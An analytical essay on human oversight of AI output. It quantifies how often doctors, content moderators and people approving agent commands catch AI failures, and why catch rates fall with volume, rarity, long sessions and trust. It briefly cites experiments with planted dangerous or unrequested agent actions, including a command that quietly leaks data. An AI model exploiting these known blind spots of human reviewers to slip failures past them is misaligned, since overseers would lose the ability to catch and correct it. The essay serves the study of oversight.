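These figures are detection rates. The doctors' catch rates are unknown because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma. If 40% did, the catch rate fell from 71% to 56%. A hospital that measured its doctors' performance before buying the AI, then relied on them as a backup, would have counted on the higher figure.

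The main objection is that the study compared two periods. Random assignment makes it unlikely that doctors kept the AI for patients who looked more likely to have adenomas, but it doesn't rule out other changes between the periods, in the patients, the staffing or the pace of work. The confidence interval is also almost identical to one calculated by treating all 1,443 examinations as independent. Only 19 doctors performed them, so the true uncertainty would be larger if a few doctors changed much more than the rest.

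Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which makes that less of a worry. They called it "a genuine change in behavior", and it may have been a change in behaviour more than a loss of skill. The study ended in March 2022, only a few months after the centres began using the AI, and doctors who had done thousands of examinations are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in that time. They may have got used to the AI prompting them and searched less actively without it. If so, regular sessions without the AI might restore their attention quickly.

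Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, considers it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling from AI, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* The researchers want further studies of less experienced staff. Doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that the 19 doctors in the study had, and a before-and-after comparison could not detect that.

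### What the FDA asks for

US rules on some medical software depend on a clinician being able to check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the law.

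Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, which rules out the AI readers of mammograms and brain scans above. It must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decisions rather than direct them. Finally, the developer must intend the software to let professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

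To meet that criterion, FDA guidance recommends that developers:

- state what the software is for and who should use it;
- identify the medical information it needs;
- describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm;
- show the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data.

Showing what is missing is a good idea, given how badly the doctors in the drafting study handled omissions. But every item on the list concerns what the software or its labelling provides, not what the clinician does with it. The guidance comes closest to requiring proof in a remark that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. It sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't call for tests of whether clinicians reject wrong recommendations.

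This is partly because the law refers to what the software is *intended* to enable. A developer can satisfy it by giving doctors good information, even if they never read it. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

The agency knows about automation bias. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) distinguish following wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. They say the bias increases in urgent situations, when people have no time to consider other information.

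FDA therefore doesn't accept that clinicians can independently review software meant for urgent decisions. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may not be regulated as a device, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is. Software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also counts as a device.

This distinction is sensible, and it is one of the few places where a regulator says outright that a human check can't be relied on. But it is also unclear, because Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical". The test also depends on the decision's urgency, not the clinician's workload. A doctor with two hours for 100 routine decisions has 72 seconds for each, even if none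 is urgent.

The agency lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of software that can qualify as a non-device. The criterion on independent review guards against clinicians accepting too many recommendations, but the usual problem with these warnings is that clinicians reject nearly all of them. A developer could meet all four criteria with a system whose warnings doctors override 90% of the time, and the guidance would not require anyone to find out how many of those overrides were mistakes.

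## Human moderators behind automated content moderation

In the Swedish screening trial, software chose which mammograms got a second reading, but a radiologist still looked at every one. Social media companies rely on software much more heavily, and their moderators see only a small selection of posts. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish figures on their content moderation every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the figures must include the error rates of automated systems. They provide a good deal of information about posts that platforms removed by mistake, but much less about harmful posts that moderators let through.

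### From classifier to reviewer

A *classifier* is a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the software then removes some posts itself or shows them to fewer people. It sends others to human reviewers, giving priority to those that could cause severe harm, are spreading quickly or probably break a rule. Reviewers also look at posts that users have reported, but they never see most of the rest.

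Suppose first that the classifier only flags posts and people make every decision. The classifier's *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags, so

overall catch rate = classifier recall × reviewer catch rate

Out of 1,000 rule-breaking posts, a classifier with a recall of 0.9 flags 900. Reviewers who catch 90% of those remove 810, which gives an overall catch rate of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Of the 190 posts that stay up, reviewers wrongly approved 90 and never saw the other 100, so even perfect reviewers could remove only 900.

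If the software also removes posts itself, the formula becomes

overall catch rate = share removed automatically + share sent to people × reviewer catch rate

Suppose the software removes 600 of the 1,000 harmful posts and sends another 300 to human reviewers. Reviewers who catch 90% of those bring the total removed to 870, and reviewers who catch 50% bring it to 750. The second group is far worse, but the platform removes only 14% fewer harmful posts, and an improvement in the software could easily hide the difference.

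User reports give reviewers a second chance to catch posts the classifier missed. But someone has to see a post before reporting it, and people in a like-minded group may never report a hateful post.

The classifier and the reviewers may also miss the same violations. Meta trains its software on reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers don't recognise a new slur and mark posts containing it as harmless, the classifier can learn to let such posts through.

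### What reported accuracy measures

The first DSA reports in a standard format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the performance figures that platforms gave for their automated systems. *Accuracy* is the share of all items that a system classifies correctly, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that break a rule.

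| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

These figures describe the software, so none of them is a catch rate for human reviewers. Accuracy is a poor measure even of the software's performance. Facebook reports 100% accuracy although its systems miss nearly half of the violations, which is possible because most posts break no rule. In a million posts with 1,000 violations, a system with Facebook's recall and precision would be 99.95% accurate while missing 480 violations and wrongly flagging about 22 other posts.

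YouTube's figures are stranger, because a recall of 0.15% means that the software catches about one violation in 670. Together, the three figures imply that about 1.1% of the items broke a rule, so software that flagged nothing would also have been about 98.9% accurate. YouTube reports a recall of 99.96% for advertisements, so the low recall for other content probably comes from an unusual way of counting.

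TikTok's 93.8% may not be recall in the usual sense either. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the same period. If the two figures come from the same calculation, TikTok divided by only the violations it found, so harmful videos that nobody noticed would not affect the result.

TikTok's reported accuracy also rose when its definition changed. In September 2023, TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) defined accuracy as the share of appealed items that the company did not reinstate, and gave about 94%. Its *DSA Transparency report* for the last quarter of that year instead used the share of decisions that the company upheld or maintained, which was 98.6%. If the second definition counted removals that nobody appealed as correct, both figures could describe the same performance, with users appealing about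 23% of removals.

### What people still decide

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and 94.1% of those removals involved no human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). On Facebook, software made 81% of the removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025. Meta's figures show that this share depends heavily on the rule involved:

| Facebook policy | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appealed removals reversed |
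|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |

Human reviewers mostly decide cases that depend on context. A classifier can often recognise nudity from the image alone, but a threat and a joke between friends can use the same words. Reviewers therefore play a larger role in catching threats and bullying than the overall figure of 81% suggests.

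Platforms also disagree about what counts as automatic. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with an EU database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. In the database, X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made many of them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram labelled none as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automation elsewhere. YouTube's share of automated decisions differed widely between the two sources. These discrepancies make it hard to say how much moderation people do on YouTube or X.

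The number of moderators varies widely by language. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the reports for late 2025, counts 2,961 Spanish-speaking and 1,923 Portuguese-speaking moderators for Facebook and Instagram together. The two platforms share 25 speakers of Danish, three of Estonian, two of Latvian and one of Maltese. YouTube has 24 moderators who speak Danish, TikTok has 11 and X has none. X's moderators cover nine of the EU's 24 official languages.

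The large Spanish and Portuguese teams also handle posts from Latin America and elsewhere, so they are less well staffed than their size suggests. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* estimates that both languages get far fewer moderators per unit of content than English does. Meta has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content that can be judged without language skills, such as nudity. But a reviewer who can't read Maltese is unlikely to catch a threat written in it.

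### Appeals and reversals

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions in the act's first two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. In late 2025, the reversal rate was 46% at TikTok, 40% at Instagram, 30% at Facebook, 27% at YouTube and 6% at X. X's rate is low because three-quarters of complaints there never reached a decision. X reversed roughly 24% of those that did.

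A *reversal rate* is the share of contested decisions that the platform changes. Most contested decisions are restrictions on posts or accounts, because when a moderator approves a harmful post, whoever posted it has no reason to complain. The rate therefore mainly reflects mistaken enforcement.

People also choose which decisions to contest, so TikTok can reverse 46% of contested decisions and still report 97.6% precision. TikTok received about 15 million complaints in six months and reported taking about 259 million actions on its own initiative. If all the complaints concerned those actions, TikTok reversed about 2.7% of the actions and left 97.3% in place. That share is very close to the reported precision, so TikTok may be counting every unchallenged decision as correct.

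Meta publishes a similar measure, the *automation overturn rate*, the share of automated actions it later reverses. For Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta warns that it restores some posts it removed correctly and never restores others it removed by mistake. The rate isn't simply related to the number of reviewers. Spanish had the most reviewers, and its rate was 20.6%.

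Complaints from people who reported a post are more useful for finding misses. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.94 million complaints about ordinary posts that it had left up after a report. It then removed 190,252 posts, about one for every ten complaints. In Meta's judgement, those were violations that the first decision had missed. These figures don't give a catch rate, because many people who see a harmful post never report it, and some who do won't complain when the platform leaves it up.

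Outside reviewers disagree with the platforms more often. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The 70% applies only to decisions that someone chose to dispute. By the centre's judgement, about 980 of the decisions were misses. That would be a miss rate of about 10% if moderators had dealt with 10,000 hateful posts in all, or about 1% if they had dealt with 100,000.

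Reports from *trusted flaggers* come closer to a test of human reviewers. These are expert organisations that national authorities have approved to report illegal content, so most of what they report should be a real violation. Meta says people review all such notices. In the first half of 2025, 317 of the 401 notices that trusted flaggers sent to Facebook (79%) led to a removal. That excludes another 339 notices that Meta couldn't assign to Facebook or Instagram because of a technical fault, none of which led to a removal. Counting all of them as Facebook notices would lower the rate to 43%.

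For the second half of the year, Facebook reported 1,116 actions after about 2,200 notices from trusted flaggers, about one for every two notices. But Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculates three actions per 100 pieces of reported content, presumably because one notice can list many posts. The success rate ranges from 3% to 79%, depending on the period and the method. Flaggers can also be wrong, and Meta handles their notices through a dedicated channel, so even a reliable rate might not apply to ordinary posts.

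### Workload and disagreement

Meta's report doesn't state how many items its reviewers handle per shift, how long they spend on each, or what quotas and accuracy targets they have. The Danish study found the same omissions across the industry. Few platforms even disclose whether moderators work full time, and some count a moderator who speaks three languages as three moderators.

TikTok's published totals are not enough to work out how long its moderators spend on each video. If people were involved in 5.9% of its 104 million removals in early 2026, they handled about 6.1 million. As a rough calculation, that would be about 13 per working day for each of TikTok's 3,738 EU moderators. A moderator might have watched 20 videos to find those 13, which would allow 21 minutes per video in a seven-hour shift, or 500 videos, which would allow 50 seconds each.

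Complaints could add considerably to moderators' work. TikTok received about 2.5 million a month in late 2025. If people handled them all, each moderator would make about 33 more decisions per working day. The reports don't show whether people or software handled them.

Meta could probably calculate its reviewers' catch rate already, because it regularly audits random samples of their decisions against its own standards. If the samples include posts that reviewers left up, Meta would only need to publish the share of violations that reviewers stopped. YouTube tests its moderators before it introduces a rule. According to its account on disinfocode.eu, a small experienced group first tries to separate acceptable from unacceptable content under the new guidelines. If the group is very accurate, YouTube extends the test to moderators with other backgrounds, languages and levels of experience.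 That should reveal rules that moderators interpret differently, but the account includes no scores.

A change in Instagram's figures suggests how much human judgements can differ. Meta measures the *prevalence* of violating content by having reviewers label samples. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) shows the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training and procedures for reviewers.

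If the amount of nudity hadn't changed and the new labels were right, the earlier reviewers had recognised only about 65% of it, using the midpoint of each range. This is indirect evidence, and the retrained reviewers may have labelled too much. But nudity is one of the easier categories, and it's worrying that reviewer training could raise the result by half. The same problem affects recall, since a company can only count the violations its labellers recognise.

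### TikTok's smaller workforce

TikTok has reduced its EU moderation staff by 41%, from the 6,354 people it reported in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. Over roughly the same period, its EU users increased from 159 million in late 2024 (TikTok, 2025) to 189 million, so each moderator is now responsible for about twice as many users.

Euronews (2024) reports that TikTok presents automated moderation as its default and uses people to add context and improve its software. TikTok argues that the automated decisions are precise. That is a reasonable reply to users who fear wrongful removals, but it doesn't show whether TikTok now misses more harmful videos.

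The Danish study raises concerns about those misses. The number of Danish-speaking moderators at TikTok fell from 27 in 2023 to 11 in late 2025, although people aged 8 to 17 account for an estimated 43% of the time spent on the platform in Denmark. A smaller team working at the same pace reviews fewer Danish videos, and software may miss local slang.

Still, replacing moderators with new software could improve the overall catch rate. If the laid-off moderators caught 60% of the violations sent to them and the software catches 70% of the same violations, TikTok will remove more harmful videos. It will remove fewer if the software catches only 50%. TikTok has not published either rate.

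TikTok reported removing about 19 million items in the 2024 report and about 104 million in the latest one. These totals alone don't show why removals rose. TikTok's software may have improved, users may have posted more violations, or the company may have changed what it counts.

According to Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, the Digital Services Act has no specific rules on moderation resources, so TikTok doesn't have to keep a particular number of moderators. The Act allows automated moderation, provided that platforms are transparent about it and enforce their rules diligently. Measuring the share of automated moderation errors that human moderators catch would help to show whether they do.

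### Meta's lighter enforcement

In January 2025, Meta chose to intervene less often, announcing changes meant to allow more speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that more targeted use of automated systems helped reduce mistakes. By the end of the year, Meta was reporting that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram.

Wrongful removals look rare as a share of all content because the total includes all the harmless posts that nobody acted on. Meta removed less than 1% of content in the third quarter. If it removed exactly 1%, and wrongly removed 0.1% of all content, one removal in ten would be a mistake.

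Critics worry more about what Meta now leaves up. An analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited in the Danish study, found that Meta had cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Meta's best reply is that the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed about the same in the last quarter of 2025. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% after the company adjusted its detection software.

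Prevalence is the closest measure here to a residual failure rate, because it counts violations that remain after both software and people have acted. If it stayed level all year, much of the moderation that Meta dropped may have been unnecessary. But Meta also changed its rules. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so prevalence can stay level while users see more of what the old rules prohibited. The prevalence figures also aren't specific to the EU, where the 74% drop occurred.

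A fair comparison would apply the 2024 rules to random samples of posts from before and after the change, using the same trained labellers. Meta is instead starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same violations as the software that removes posts, prevalence will look lower than it is.

### Where software does better

Software has some advantages over human moderators. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of moderation under the DSA, found that automation was associated with faster and more uniform enforcement, while manual moderation often took longer and varied more between countries. Some of that variation is appropriate, since countries have different laws. But two users who post the same image under the same rule should normally get the same decision, and that is harder to achieve with a thousand moderators than with one program.

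Response speed depends on more than automation, though. YouTube handled 57% of user notices about illegal content automatically in late 2025 and had a median response time of zero hours. X automated only 1% and had a median of three hours, while LinkedIn automated none and had a median of 416 hours. Most of YouTube's notices were about copyright, where software can often compare an upload with the original.

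Automation can also spare people from seeing disturbing material repeatedly. Once Meta identifies an image as a violation, its matching software can find and remove identical or nearly identical copies. Meta acknowledges that reviewing can expose people to graphic content, and it requires its contractors to provide psychological support. Sending reviewers every copy of a known abuse video would cause more distress and add little to the catch rate.

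Uniform enforcement also repeats mistakes. If a moderator wrongly marks one harmless image as a violation, matching software may remove every copy until someone corrects the entry. In late 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake. Monitoring appeals can help Meta find such bugs, because people complain when their posts are removed. If a bug made the software overlook harmful posts, the people who posted them would have nothing to appeal, and Meta would have to rely on user reports or its own samples to discover the problem.

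## Why catch rates fall, and where the cases differ

In the studies described so far, people checking AI output caught between 13.6% and about 88% of its failures. The table compares those results. Anthropic and Yan tested approvals of agent actions, and medical researchers produced the other results. The last row is a comparison that involves no AI failures. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cancers into a hospital's ordinary breast screening.

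| Task | Failures | Catch rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a coding agent's commands | Planted | 13.6% | One dangerous command per session |
| Rating mammograms beside an AI's suggestion | Planted | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | 12 of 40 suggestions wrong |
| Editing AI-drafted replies to patients | Planted | About 33% | Four of 18 drafts faulty |
| Approving a simulated assistant's actions | Planted | 59.6% | Seven of 18 actions unrequested, all described in plain language |
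| Correcting notes made by speech software | Observed | About 88%, if both error figures count notes | Nearly two-thirds of notes had a significant error |
| Finding cancer in routine screening | Planted | 70% | About 1% of cases had cancer |

The table has no rows for code review or content moderation because the studies and platform reports on them don't give the share of real failures that reviewers stopped.

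No single cause explains the order of the rows. Rarity matters, but it doesn't explain why radiologists found 70% of cancers when only one case in 100 had one, while inexperienced radiologists corrected only 20% of an AI's wrong suggestions when 30% of its suggestions were wrong. Reasonable evidence supports four causes: less time per item, rarer failures, long monitoring, and trust in a system that is usually right.

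### Less time for each item

A reviewer with more items has less time for each, and some failures take time to find. *Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but miss hard-to-see ones more consistently. A longer or more attentive look could find the clearly visible targets, but extra time helps less with the hard-to-see ones. Eye tracking shows that radiologists never look directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Similarly, a code reviewer can miss a fault by never opening the file that contains it.

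Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the checking of AI drafts with a curve from search theory. If a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ). The first minutes find the most, and each further minute finds less. The example below uses five minutes for κ, as Lijo does, and adds a ceiling of 90% for faults that the reviewer would overlook however long they looked:

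catch rate = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/5))

Suppose the reviewer works 480 minutes a day, divides them equally among the items, and 2% of the items are faulty.

| Items a day | Minutes each | Catch rate | Faults stopped | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 | 77% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 56% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 34% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 19% | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 800 | 0.6 | 10% | 1.6 | 14.4 |

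When volume rises from 100 items a day to 400, the number of escaped faults rises about sevenfold. The reviewer stops almost the same number of faults at both volumes, and on this curve can never stop more than about 1.7 a day. Beyond a few hundred items a day, nearly every additional fault gets through.

The curve is an assumption, and its shape affects what a deployer should do. At 400 items a day, a reviewer who skims everything stops 1.5 faults, while one who examines a random 100 items properly and approves the rest unchecked stops 1.1. But if the reviewer spends the first minute on each item working out what it is, and finds faults only in the remaining time, skimming stops about 0.3 faults and careful sampling about 1.0. Sampling is then the better choice.

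A deployer could replace the curve with data by planting known faults, randomly assigning reviewers to different daily volumes, and recording the share of faults they catch at each volume. Each kind of fault would need its own curve. Existing logs of review time would be a poor substitute because reviewers spend longer on items that already look suspicious.

### Rarer failures

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in a laboratory search task. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people in that task missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in one image in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in 100.

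Evans and colleagues tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal caseload of 14 radiologists. That raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little for anyone to notice. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

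The clinic and the test session differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the test session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, so it is unlikely to explain the lower catch rate there, but radiologists might also have been busier or interrupted more often in the clinic. The estimate is also rough, because with 50 cancers, a 30% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. The study is still the best field evidence available, since the same cancers appeared in both settings.

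Most research attributes the effect to the reviewer's criterion, the amount of evidence they require before reporting a problem. In a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, Caruso and colleagues found a large shift towards answering "nothing there" when targets were rare, and no significant change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which may mean that the published average is too high. In most of the studies, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, so the results are weak evidence about an AI that fails once in 1,000 actions.

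A stricter criterion may not fully explain why the radiologists missed more in the clinic than in the test session. Their false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the test. On the standard model of signal detection, a criterion strict enough to produce that drop would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but misses rose to about 30%. The other 13 points would have to come from something else, perhaps poorer attention, although the false-alarm figures are too uncertain to be sure.

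Adding reviewers may not help if rarity affects them all in the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. When the typical voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. A deployer could instead let any one reviewer stop an item. Three reviewers who each catch 48.9% of failures would together catch 87% if their misses were independent, but Epping and colleagues warn that rarity pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. Three reviewers would also raise more false alarms than one.

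### Long monitoring

Vigilance research began with Mackworth's 1948 experiments, which used a task even more monotonous than approving commands. People watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on people who supervise automation, concludes that people get significantly worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals as they spend longer on a task. It also cites several studies suggesting that people can't sustain efficient attention for hours.

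It is less clear how much of this applies to reviewing AI output. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used signals that vanished, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An agent's permission prompt also stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose attention lapses briefly can still catch a failure by going back to the item before answering.

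Researchers also disagree about why detection declines. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) describe monitoring as hard, stressful mental work, which suggests that people tire. Others think it is so monotonous that people stop paying attention. Reviewers need rest if the cause is fatigue, but they may need more to do if it is monotony.

A recent experiment supports boredom as an explanation for misses and links it to rare targets. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The task was online and attention was self-reported, so the result may not apply to trained reviewers.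 But mind wandering would help explain why the radiologists' misses rose by more than a stricter criterion predicts.

Evidence from actual review work is mixed. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. But in Ancker's study of clinical warnings, clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a warning. A safety case should probably allow for a decline over a session, but nobody has established a standard size for it.

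### Trust in a system that is usually right

A reviewer who trusts an AI may look less carefully, or may see an error and accept it anyway. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied the reliability of an automated system. People detected more of its failures when it was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand.

Other results are weaker. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an automated adviser's reliability had no significant overall effect on how often people correctly rejected its advice. Higher reliability made people reject bad advice less often only when the adviser showed more of the basis for its recommendations. So transparency doesn't necessarily keep reviewers sceptical.

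The size of the effect may depend on whether reviewers form their own view first. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's verdict. Wrong verdicts lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. In the mammogram experiment, where reviewers saw the AI's suggestion from the start, accuracy was 37 to 60 points lower with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. Some of the gap between the two results arises because the first compares accuracy with unaided readings and the second with readings made after correct suggestions, but seeing the AI's answer first could also matter a great deal.

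In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes identified the true category despite a wrong AI estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A test that measured only whether they recognised the correct category would have counted that 19.4% as catches.

Trust can also keep growing without being justified. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* argues that each satisfactory use makes people rely on a system more, while severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. The argument is theoretical and offers no new data, but it fits the experience of operators whose equipment almost never fails.

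### How a better AI can lower the catch rate

As an AI improves, its failures become rarer and its reviewers trust it more, so they may catch a smaller share of those failures. In Lijo's model, this can happen even if the reviewer knows the AI's exact error rate and makes no mistakes of judgement.

Suppose a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and 600 minutes to repair if it escapes. The reviewer should keep checking as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute of later work on average. This holds until the chance that the item still contains an undetected fault falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The table applies Lijo's formulas to four error rates.

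| AI's error rate | Time spent checking | Catch rate | Items still faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer spends over 11 minutes less on each item, and just as many faulty items remain after review. At these costs, the shorter review is sensible. But a safety case that still used the old 92% catch rate would put the residual failure rate at about 0.08%, a tenth of the true figure.

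Real reviewers are unlikely to adjust so neatly. In Wolfe's laboratory task, reducing the frequency of targets from 10% to 1% raised the miss rate from 16% to 30%. If reviewers of an AI responded the same way, the residual failure rate would fall from 1.6% to 0.3%. The better AI would still be clearly safer, but the improvement would be about fivefold instead of the tenfold given by the formula with a constant catch rate.

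A falling catch rate can do the most damage when a target relies on an excellent reviewer. If an AI fails once in 100 actions and a person catches 99% of the failures, one action in 10,000 is an uncaught failure. If the AI then becomes ten times more reliable but the catch rate falls to 90%, the rate of uncaught failures is still one in 10,000. If the reviewer already misses 30% of failures, a falling catch rate can't cancel out a tenfold improvement, because missing every failure would only multiply the miss rate by 3.3.

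### Where the cases differ

The same person could have very different catch rates when approving an agent's actions, reviewing code, treating patients or moderating content, because each job provides different information and different chances to act on it.

**Seeing the error.** A command can be harmful because of something elsewhere in the system that the prompt doesn't show. A code reviewer can usually read the whole change and run it. A moderator sees the post but may not know the slang or the history between two users. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written clinical notes, collects earlier results on how often clinicians catch omissions. Clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4%. When single words were missing and the gap was evident from the text itself, twelve radiologists found 61.8% on average, with individual rates from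 42% to 92%. Doctors editing drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of omissions. The studies used different texts and readers, but an omission is presumably easier to find when a reviewer has something to compare the text with.

**Undoing the action.** A late catch helps only if someone can still prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which stops or corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system. Developers can revert a bad code change, and a platform can remove a post, although some people will already have been harmed. Nobody can recall a password that an agent has published. If reviewers miss 40% of failures at approval and staff undo half of those before they cause harm, the effective miss rate is 20%. For irreversible actions it stays at 40%, so a deployer should use separate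 figures for reversible and irreversible actions.

**Getting feedback.** Prompt feedback can make rare failures harder to catch. In Caruso's meta-analysis, the shift towards answering "nothing there" was larger when people were told after every item whether they had been right, probably because they nearly always learned that nothing had been there. Someone approving an agent's commands may learn something similar each time an approved command runs without visible trouble. The effect could be worse than in the laboratory, because approving a command that quietly leaks data also looks correct. Moderators hear mostly from users whose posts they removed, which could teach them to remove less. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer a year or more later, if at all, and a bug report may reach the programmer but never the reviewer who approved the code.

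**Checking everything or a selection.** Good selection gives the reviewer more time per item and makes failures more common among the items reviewed. Suppose that, in the capacity example of 400 items and eight faults, software picks out 100 items that contain seven of the faults. The reviewer could spend 4.8 minutes on each and stop about 3.9 faults, compared with 1.5 by skimming all 400. Yan's experiment is a reason not to expect a further gain from greater alertness, since participants caught no more bad actions without the routine prompts.

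When an AI selects cases for review, a reviewer's mistake can also become final. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates checks on food-aid payments in which staff give unflagged cases an ordinary review but don't recheck flagged ones. The ordinary review can therefore catch errors that the AI misses, but not errors that the reviewer of a flagged case fails to correct. Lowering the AI's detection rate from 80% to 60% left 25 jurisdictions meeting the target, while the same reduction in the reviewers' correction rate left 24. This suggests that the performance of reviewers can matter slightly more than that of the AI.

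### Whether people catch different errors

A human reviewer with a low catch rate could still be valuable if they caught the failures that automated checks miss. Radpour argues generally for combining people and AI on these grounds, and cites a clinical study in which AI decision support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. The study is good evidence that a second, different check can help, but it tested AI supporting doctors, not people checking AI.

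Human reviewers may be able to catch omissions that an AI checker misses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that one AI model, asked to score clinical notes for accuracy and completeness, flagged 90.9% of notes with added or altered facts but only 19.9% of notes with something missing. Doctors editing drafted messages caught both kinds of error at about the same rate. If 100 faulty notes were split evenly between the two kinds of error, the model would flag about 55. A doctor who independently caught 30% of the rest would add about 13, of which 12 would be notes with omissions.

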